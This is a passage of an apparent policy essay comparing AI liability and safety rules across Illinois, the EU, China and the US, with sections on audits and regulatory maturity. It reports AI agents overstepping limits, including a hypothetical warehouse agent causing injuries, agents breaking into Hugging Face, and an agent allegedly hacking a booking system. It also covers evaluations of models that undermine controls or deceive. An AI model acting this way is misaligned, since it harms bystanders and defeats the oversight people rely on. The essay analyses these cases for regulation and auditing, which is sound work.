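In Illinois, ignoring the warning would break the law only if the developer's framework had promised to fix such weaknesses before release. But the state also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer announced that its agents reliably stayed within their limits, it could be penalized for that statement even if it was not penalized for the release.

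The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the developer promised, so releasing a model with a known and serious weakness could itself be a breach. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice, it would almost certainly have to mention the weakness in any honest model report for the AI Office.

The Chinese filing process would probably miss the weakness. It tests a model's answers, and an agent sold only to warehouse operators may not count as a service for the public.

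The FRONTIER Act would produce the most paperwork before the accident, which happens on day 42. Suppose the verifier delivers its report on the day of the release. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Department also gets the report that day, the developer and the verifier finish exchanging replies by day 21, and the developer must publish a redacted copy by day 30.

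Commerce would therefore have known about the weakness for six weeks. It could have ordered an extra assessment, but it could have suspended the model only if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the verifier thought the weakness was serious but not imminently catastrophic, officials could do little except monitor it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, sums up the problem: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

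### Reports and penalties afterwards

Illinois officials would hear about the accident within 72 hours, because the damage exceeds $1 billion and the loss of control injured people. In Europe, the Code of Practice sets the deadlines, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which might include some food warehouses. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents require the companies that run the affected networks to report the accident, but those companies may not know whose model the agent was using.

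The maximum penalties range from 0.05% to 30% of the $2 billion in damage. The lowest is Illinois's maximum for a first violation, and the highest is the EU's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum would be $42 million, or 2.1%, if the release broke the developer's framework and a court counted every day until the accident. A regulator might never impose the maximum, and none of the money would go to the victims.

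### Who gets compensation

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act leave compensation to existing state law, under which the 12 injured people would have a strong negligence case. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain in Lawfare, a developer owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The warehouse owners could claim for their stock and equipment on the same basis. The shops probably could not recover their lost sales, because American courts seldom award negligence damages for financial loss alone.

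The software company that built the agent may also be liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the law can divide responsibility among several companies. The contract between the software company and the warehouse owner that hired the agent may limit the owner's claim. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) would give companies wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. The exception is sensible because the people living near the warehouse never had a chance to negotiate.

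In the EU, the result depends on who suffered the loss. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets the injured people sue the developer and the software company without proving fault. An insurer that has paid someone's hospital bills can take over that person's claim. If the companies are insolvent, member states may set up a compensation scheme for injured people, preferably without public money. The businesses bore nearly all the financial loss but cannot claim under the directive. They would have to prove fault under national law, where the auditor's warning would help them.

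Chinese courts would also start from fault, and the written warning would be good evidence of it. If a court treated the agent as a product, the Civil Code would let the injured people seek punitive damages from a maker that knew of the defect.

The damage is above $1 billion, so SB 3444 would protect a merely careless developer from the warehouse owners' claims if it had published and followed its protocol. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would have to pay the owners even if it had been careful.

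The position of the 12 injured people is less clear under both bills. They are far too few to meet the casualty threshold in Illinois's SB 3444, so they could argue that only the property damage is a critical harm and that the developer has no immunity for their injuries. Under the ARCH Act, they would need to argue the opposite, that the warehouses' losses made the accident a catastrophe and that their injuries are part of it. Neither bill specifies whether such injuries count, though adding a sentence to each would settle this.

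### What the laws and bills have in common

Most of these rules rely on plans that developers write for themselves. An Illinois auditor compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, and SB 3444 grants immunity to a developer that follows its own protocol. Under the EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act, an outsider also judges whether the precautions are good enough, but still starts from the developer's documents. The ARCH Act requires no plan, and of the rules that do use plans, China's rely on them least, because officials publish pass marks and ask their own questions.

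The American laws and bills also reserve their special rules for very large accidents. If the warehouse accident had caused $900 million in damage, SB 3444's immunity would not apply. Neither would the ARCH Act's strict liability, unless a court found that the shutdown had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, which counts as a catastrophe whatever the damage. Without that finding, the victims would have the same ordinary negligence claim under both bills, even though the bills were written for opposite purposes. No US frontier law would help the customer harmed in an Australian case that Axios describes, which falls far below the thresholds. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed that customer.

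Finally, government officials do nearly all the enforcement. Only the ARCH Act would give victims a new right to sue, and it would also let the state's attorney general seek penalties. If the responsible office lacks staff or has other priorities, a developer may break its safety duties without consequence until someone is hurt.

The main difference is how much a developer's record of obeying or breaking safety rules affects its liability in court after the accident.

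### When obeying the rules protects a developer

In American negligence law, meeting a safety standard is ordinarily evidence of care but does not by itself defeat a claim. Courts treat the standard as a minimum, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit on an icy road may still be negligent.

Following common industry practice doesn't prove that a developer was careful either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found the owner careless because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that the developer in the warehouse accident should have fixed the weakness, even if no competitor would have done so and the developer had passed its Illinois audit.

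This rule would apply in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, because neither the Illinois act nor the federal one displaces it. Illinois will let a developer satisfy the state act by complying with an equivalent federal law, but this protects the developer only from the state's penalties. Similarly, in the EU, following the Code of Practice helps a developer with the Commission, but a court hearing an injury claim would still ask whether the product was safe.

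A legislature can instead make compliance a complete defense. For nearly 30 years, Michigan protected drug makers from most product liability suits if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug. It repealed that protection in a law that took effect in 2024. SB 3444 would go further in one respect, because the developer would gain immunity without any official's approval.

At the other extreme, compliance does not affect liability. Weil explains that under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbor's hand has to pay no matter how good the cage was. The ARCH Act takes this approach for catastrophes, so an excellent audit would not reduce what the developer owed. The developer would still have a reason to act on the audit, since preventing an accident would avoid the damages.

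In other designs, safety measures count but are not decisive. Under the product liability act proposed by the Future of Life Institute (2026), courts would consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model is defective. A developer that tested thoroughly would have a better defense, but a plaintiff could still show that the tests missed an obvious danger.

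### When breaking the rules proves carelessness

American courts give more weight to a defendant's violation of a safety law than to its compliance with one. If a statute aims to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred, many states treat an unexcused violation as negligence in itself. In Illinois, a jury can find negligence from the violation alone, but the defendant may try to show that it acted reasonably anyway.

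The Illinois audit law creates no private right of action, but it preserves existing remedies, so victims may still be able to cite a violation in an ordinary negligence suit. They would argue that the act obliges the developer to follow its own framework, so breaking the framework breaks the law. The developer would reply that the legislature never wrote the particular rule at issue. No court has ruled on this. The victims' argument seems stronger for the warehouse accident than for a suicide linked to a chatbot, because the act is meant to prevent catastrophes.

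Even then, the violation has to be connected to the harm. If the developer published its framework a month late, it broke the law, but the delay did not cause the ammonia leak.

In the EU, the injured people could try to use the directive's presumption that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule. They would have a reasonable chance, because the warehouse accident fits the purpose of the AI Act's systemic risk rules much better than one wrong answer to one user does. In China's Ultraman case, the court took its standard of care largely from the Interim Measures, which suggests that Chinese courts may reason similarly.

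### A warning as evidence

The auditor's report could be the most valuable document in the victims' case. It would show that the developer knew about the danger, and it might turn a negligence claim into one for recklessness, which could allow punitive damages in many states. Under SB 3444, the report could decide the warehouse owners' case, because recklessness removes the developer's immunity.

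Victims would have a good chance of obtaining the audit report. An Illinois developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. Both measures exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, but a judge could still order the developer to produce them. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but they do not similarly exclude a warning the developer received before the accident.

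For the same reason, developers may prefer auditors who write vaguely. Suppose the weakness has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and fixing it would cost $12 million. The expected harm is $20 million, so the developer should fix it. Suppose also that victims would win 80% of the time if the evidence included a clear warning, but only 40% if the warning were vague.

After a clear warning, the developer's expected payments are

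1% × 80% × $2 billion = $16 million,

so it spends the $12 million. After a vague warning they are only $8 million, so it leaves the weakness alone. The clear warning has made the developer behave well, but the developer would have been $4 million better off without it. It has that much reason to choose an auditor who says the weakness "merits continued attention".

Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in the nuclear industry, citing research which found that Japan's regulatory system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. But they also argue that good records help responsible companies. They cite another study in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. Both findings are plausible, because records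 help a company that acts on what it learns but hurt one that learns of a danger and does nothing.

Legislators could reduce the temptation by keeping the reports out of court. Congress already bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. The EU has taken a smaller step by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

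Keeping audit reports out of court would deprive the victims of the warehouse accident of their best proof that the developer knew. It would be better to make vague reports risky for the auditor. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since verifiers must certify that their reports omit nothing material and can lose their licenses. Illinois requires auditors to sign their reports and describe their methods, but it doesn't license them.

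### What a safe harbor gives up

A safe harbor gives developers a reason to accept checks that they might otherwise resist. It is most useful where the government cannot or will not make the checks compulsory. But once a developer has met the conditions, further care no longer reduces what it expects to pay. The Institute for Law & AI stresses that liability grows automatically with the risk, and a complete safe harbor gives up that advantage.

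The reward can be less than complete immunity. Ohio's data breach law gives companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework a defense against certain negligence claims, while Connecticut's protects them only from punitive damages. Kierans and colleagues suggest linking certification to a cap on liability, as nuclear law does. With a $1 billion cap, the developer in the warehouse accident would still lose a great deal, but the victims or a public fund would bear half of the damage.

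A legislature could also withdraw the protection from any developer that released a model with an unresolved written warning. That would directly address the warehouse accident. But a clear warning would then remove the developer's protection as well as help the plaintiffs, so developers would have even more reason to prefer vague reports. The rule would work best if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

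## Is the law keeping pace?

The worry that law lags behind technology is much older than modern AI. In 1980, David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

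Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, argued in 2011 that regulators face a "pacing problem". ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) quotes his definition: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts his argument and applies it to AI.

Keeping pace could mean passing rules soon after a risk appears, having rules that still fit the technology when they take effect, or enforcing them. A government can do well at one of these and badly at another.

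### How long the rules took

The table gives dates for the main rules up to December 5, 2026. The starting date for the three American state laws is February 2024, when Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, because all three grew out of that bill.

| Rules | First proposal or trigger | Enacted | Duties apply | Months from start to duties | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 9 | Yes; officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in one 2026 campaign |
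| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | June 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 32 | None known |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Commission proposal, September 2022 | October 2024 | December 2026 | 50 | No claims possible yet |
| California's SB 53 | SB 1047, February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act | SB 1047, February 2024 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 35 | Not yet possible |
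| Illinois's yearly audits | SB 1047, February 2024 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 47 | Not yet possible |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | Grok images, December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 | None known |
| US controls on model releases | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | No new statute | June 2026 | 2 | No fine, but two models left the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft, June 2026 | Not enacted | | | |

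China acted much faster than the EU after ChatGPT's release, mainly because its regulators could issue rules themselves after publishing one draft. The EU's rules needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

Much of the delay in regulating AI comes after legislators vote. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 22, 2026 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026), and the House passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The governor signed it about six weeks later, but the first audits aren't due until 2028, almost 18 months after that. Developers and auditors need time to prepare, but probably less than that, since the largest developers already publish safety frameworks.

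How quickly the law appears to respond also depends on the starting date. The EU banned sexual deepfake tools within a year of the Grok images, but people had been making such deepfakes since 2017, so measured from then the ban took nine years. Britain's offense of creating intimate deepfakes took effect within about six weeks of the first Grok images, but only because Parliament had already passed it in 2025.

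In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, but passing a bill is harder. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

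In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant proposes soft law, meaning codes, standards and promises that governments can't directly enforce. Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect but argues, as Churchill did of democracy, that the alternatives are worse.

Soft law has developed quickly. On September 29, less than 12 weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on frontier safety. Lau and colleagues report that it commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. But a company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. Also in September, China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The first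 version appeared only in 2024.

Governments have passed rules at very different speeds. China was fast, and the three American states were reasonably quick for legislatures. The EU was slow except on deepfake tools, and Congress has passed no law on frontier models.

### What happened to AI in the meantime

AI improved greatly over the same period. The paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. The newer model could use tools, which may explain part of the gain.

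Another measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more, roughly a tenfold increase in less than two years.

METR also found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows over m months by a factor of

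2^(m/7).

Tasks would become about 2.4 times as long during the nine months China took, six times as long during the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits, and 24 times as long during the EU's 32 months.

New abilities matter to the law when they create dangers that its rules don't cover, so laws don't necessarily need to change every seven months. A ban on sexual deepfakes or a duty to take reasonable care doesn't become outdated because a model answers more exam questions. Task length is more relevant than exam scores, because an agent that works alone for a day can do more damage before anyone checks on it.

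### How a computing threshold ages

The American threshold for a frontier model is an example of a rule that ages badly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations. Three years later, the same number appears in the California, New York and Illinois laws and in the FRONTIER Act.

Meanwhile, developers have learned to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has continued, there have been four and a half halvings since Biden's order, and a model as capable as one at the 2023 threshold would now need only about

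10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations.

Such a model would fall far below the American threshold. It would also be below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the Commission could still designate it.

SB 1047's critics worried that cheaper computing would bring ordinary models under the law. A fixed threshold can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time.

The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to raise its computing threshold but not to lower it. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs.

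Even an increase in the thresholds could take about two and a half years, because the Under Secretary can wait up to two years between reviews and a change can't take effect until 180 days after publication. In that time, at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing needed for a given level of performance would fall about 13-fold.

The limit is meant to stop an official from extending expensive duties to startups and universities without a vote in Congress. Other bills have also left this decision to Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. Another would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial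 Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

Congress rarely passes AI laws, so a threshold that only Congress can lower may stay too high for years. One compromise would let the Under Secretary lower it for one year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress confirmed it. This would give small companies some protection and still let the government respond to a cheap model that is unexpectedly capable.

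### Models in use before their release

Duties that begin at release start too late, because developers usually use their strongest models themselves first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a report on a model only when it made the model available to a third party, and giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation wouldn't count. If a company's staff used a model for six months before launch, the public might learn nothing about it during that time.

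The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. California's SB 53 already requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But only state officials receive them, because legislators removed those risk assessments from the public disclosures before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers testing before release.

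### Misfits that legislators chose

Some rules fit badly for reasons that have little to do with the speed of technology. SB 53 didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack because nobody was hurt. The committee's analysis shows that legislators had amended the bill so that certain kinds of incident counted only if they caused harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier, broader wording might well have covered the attack, so California's mistake was due more to poor judgment or political compromise than to a lack of foresight.

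New bills can also become outdated quickly. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack. A month later, one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI models because of the attack, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

Parts of the bill should stay up to date longer than the computing threshold because they leave the details to people who can change them without a new law. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. An organization applying to become a licensed verifier would have to explain how its methods will keep up with changes in the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete.

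### Can old law do the job?

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the law shouldn't try to keep pace with technology. He sees the same pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In his view, general rules on negligence, fraud and contracts already cover most of the harm.

He distrusts new statutes for several reasons. Legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good detailed rules, and large companies have the most influence over those rules. Revising rules is also so laborious that agencies often leave outdated ones in place. The computing threshold supports at least the first point.

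The courts have given him some more support. Judge Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's suit to proceed seven months after she filed it, without needing a statute on chatbots. California sued OpenAI over the hacks four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and its public nuisance claim rests on a doctrine far older than computers.

Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, arguing that general principles aren't enough because AI systems are opaque, act autonomously and can create risks for society as a whole. The hacks illustrate the problem of autonomy, because the main federal hacking law requires intent.

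Dickinson could reply that this is a technology-specific law from the 1980s, and he does use it as a case study of what can go wrong with such laws. But the older law of negligence wasn't ready for what happened to Hugging Face either, since it seldom compensates for purely financial losses.

Old law is also slow to produce results, even when courts apply it promptly. Plaintiffs have been suing social media companies over harm to children since 2022, but Meta did not agree to settle with 52 attorneys general, for up to $17.1 billion, until August 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the chatbot cases take equally long, a comparable settlement will come in late 2028, four years after Garcia sued. The wait can be worthwhile, since the Meta settlement requires substantial changes to the company's platforms for teenagers and an independent auditor to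 check compliance.

UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that describing law as simply too early or too late overlooks what law does while companies are still developing a technology. This applies to AI, where export controls, contracts and copyright were already affecting what developers could build and sell before any legislature passed a frontier AI law.

Broad duties such as reasonable care have kept pace with AI fairly well, while numerical thresholds and narrow definitions of an incident have become outdated, in some cases within a year. Courts can extend the broad duties to new dangers, but developers may have to wait years to learn what those duties require.

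### Why counting laws says little

Legislatures are busy with bills on AI and other technology. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. Lau and colleagues' figures for California add up to 35 technology bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 alone.

Those 35 laws have little in common. Seven regulate data centers' use of energy and water, and one bars platforms from offering features such as autoplay to users under 16. Only a few concern checks on AI developers. SB 813, which grew out of Dean Ball's plan for private auditors, and AB 1405 together set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. SB 1119 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to undergo outside child safety audits.

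Counting laws also gives a strong law the same weight as a weak one. SB 53 would still have counted as one law if its maximum penalty had stayed at $10 million. Similar laws inflate the total. California, New York and Illinois have three frontier laws, but a developer can satisfy most of their requirements with a single safety framework. The number of people the laws protect would be a more useful measure. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

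Repealing or replacing laws could be an improvement. For example, if Congress passed a strong federal law that displaced the three state frontier laws, there would be one frontier law instead of three.

### Penalties and staff

Penalties are better evidence of enforcement than laws are, but the table shows no penalties under the American frontier laws or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

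The absence of penalties may mean that companies are obeying the law, that officials do not know about violations, or that investigations are unfinished. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago, so it is too early to judge. Any investigations it opens into OpenAI and Anthropic will be much better evidence.

Regulators also need people who can understand what developers send them. The Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many work on other tasks, such as promoting AI research and its use in industry. Even if all of them supervised models, they would oversee companies that each employ thousands of people.

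In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security but would not fund the position. A House committee approved a separate bill in June that would write the government's existing AI standards center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate that money separately.

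*A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) lists expanding regulators' capacity among its priorities for the new Congress. This is probably more urgent than passing another disclosure law, because a safety framework is of little use to a regulator with no staff who can evaluate it. Congress can also investigate companies itself. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to do so, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies as one of their targets.

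The fastest enforcement has come from officials who could act without first going to court. Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot, and the US government took Anthropic's models off the market in June, though outsiders can't easily check whether such decisions are justified. The American states and the EU give companies more protection against arbitrary decisions, but their frontier AI laws have led to no known penalties so far. Enforcement is therefore the weakest part of their record, though most of these laws are too new to say it has failed.

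## Is this regulation mature?

Regulation can reasonably be called mature when it has technical standards that experts broadly agree on, qualified and independent inspectors, the power to investigate accidents, a record of enforcement, and a dependable way to compensate victims. A country can have many AI laws and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe, find out why one caused an accident, or compensate the people it hurt. The older systems that regulate medicines and aircraft have all five features and do most of this fairly reliably.

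### Yardsticks from medicines and aviation

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national medicines regulators on four levels. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, the system is still developing and does part of the essential work. A level 3 system is stable and works well, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. The WHO uses more than 250 indicators, many of which concern what a regulator does, such as inspecting factories and monitoring side effects, so a good medicines law meets only some of them. Singapore's regulator became the first to reach level 4 in 2022.

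American aviation keeps learning from mistakes partly separate from punishing them. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of dangerous mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will usually waive the penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can compel evidence, but it can't fine anyone. It also doesn't write the safety rules, so it is free to criticize the FAA, which does.

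Under such a system, OpenAI could have reported most of its roughly 80 losses of control confidentially, and an independent board would have investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. But California's emergency office can't order such an investigation, and the European Commission both receives incident reports and imposes fines.

The nonprofit evaluator METR carried out what it calls a "brief independent investigation" of the Hugging Face attack, but it needed OpenAI's permission. In July 2026, METR had published a proposal on which questions outside investigators should answer after such an incident and what access they might need. An accident board would not have to negotiate for that access.

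### What inspectors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for inspecting frontier developers. It defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice | Now |
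| 2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | 2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

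At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word, while at level 4 the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so cost is a weak objection to level 2.

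Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the developer. For example, the public version of a chatbot might be well protected while the company's researchers use a more dangerous version with fewer safeguards. The company might also connect the chatbot to new tools a week after the audit. The Hugging Face attack resembles the first example, since an internal model did most of the damage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release could not have caught the problem.

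When Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing practice in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. Companies usually allowed one-off tests under confidential contracts, and sometimes did not name the evaluators. The field had no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit, and no agreement on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. AI also has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Many contributors to the paper work for organizations that perform or promote AI audits, so they have an interest in its recommendations, but they are frank about their field's weaknesses.

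Auditor independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. Financial auditing rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20%. It would need at least seven such clients to keep each below 15%. It could also take other kinds of clients, but it would still fear losing a large one.

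The Illinois audit law forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe next year's contract depends on a favorable report. They want research into other ways of paying auditors. Donations are one possibility. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026, but relying on donors would be risky for a service the law requires every year.

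### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much deeper access, although no American law yet required it. Before that, evaluators' freedom to publish had varied. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

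On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six evaluators received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

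The first heavily redacted report soon followed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points they would most want to check.

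OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

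OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter a worried employee from calling. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can at least explain publicly the limits it worked under.

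Apollo's four-month pilot is long enough for a level 2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, while Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to level 1. Level 3 would require continuous access to internal messages about safety, and someone other than the developer would have to pay. These pilots are an improvement on testing a finished model from outside, but a company that dislikes the results can decline to take part again.

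### A rough grading

The WHO designed its maturity levels for medicines regulators, but they also give a rough idea of how far AI regulation has come as of December 2026.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | 1: developers largely write their own | 2: detailed code, but no official standards yet | 2: pass marks for answers, none for catastrophic abilities |
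| Inspectors | 1: yearly audits in one state, from 2028 | 2: officials can test models, but have little experience | 2: officials test chatbots, but outsiders can't see how they decide |
| Accident investigation | 1: prosecutors can demand records, but no specialist body exists | 2: officials can demand records and access to models | 1: the government has promised rules on disclosing incidents |
| Enforcement | 2: two models withdrawn, but no known penalties under frontier laws | 1: fines possible since August, none known | 2: frequent action, with few published reasons |
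| Compensation | 2: courts accept claims, but the main questions are unsettled | 2: strict liability from December 9, but many national laws are late | 2: courts decide claims, but award little |

Some of these grades are debatable. China might deserve a 3 for enforcement if outsiders could check whether officials treat companies consistently. But it would be much harder to argue that any of the three has reached level 3 overall.

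### Why approval like that for drugs fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions needed for approval regulation, the system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether a drug can go on sale in the United States. Under approval regulation, the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. If frontier AI met those conditions, copying the FDA would be an obvious way to speed up AI regulation.

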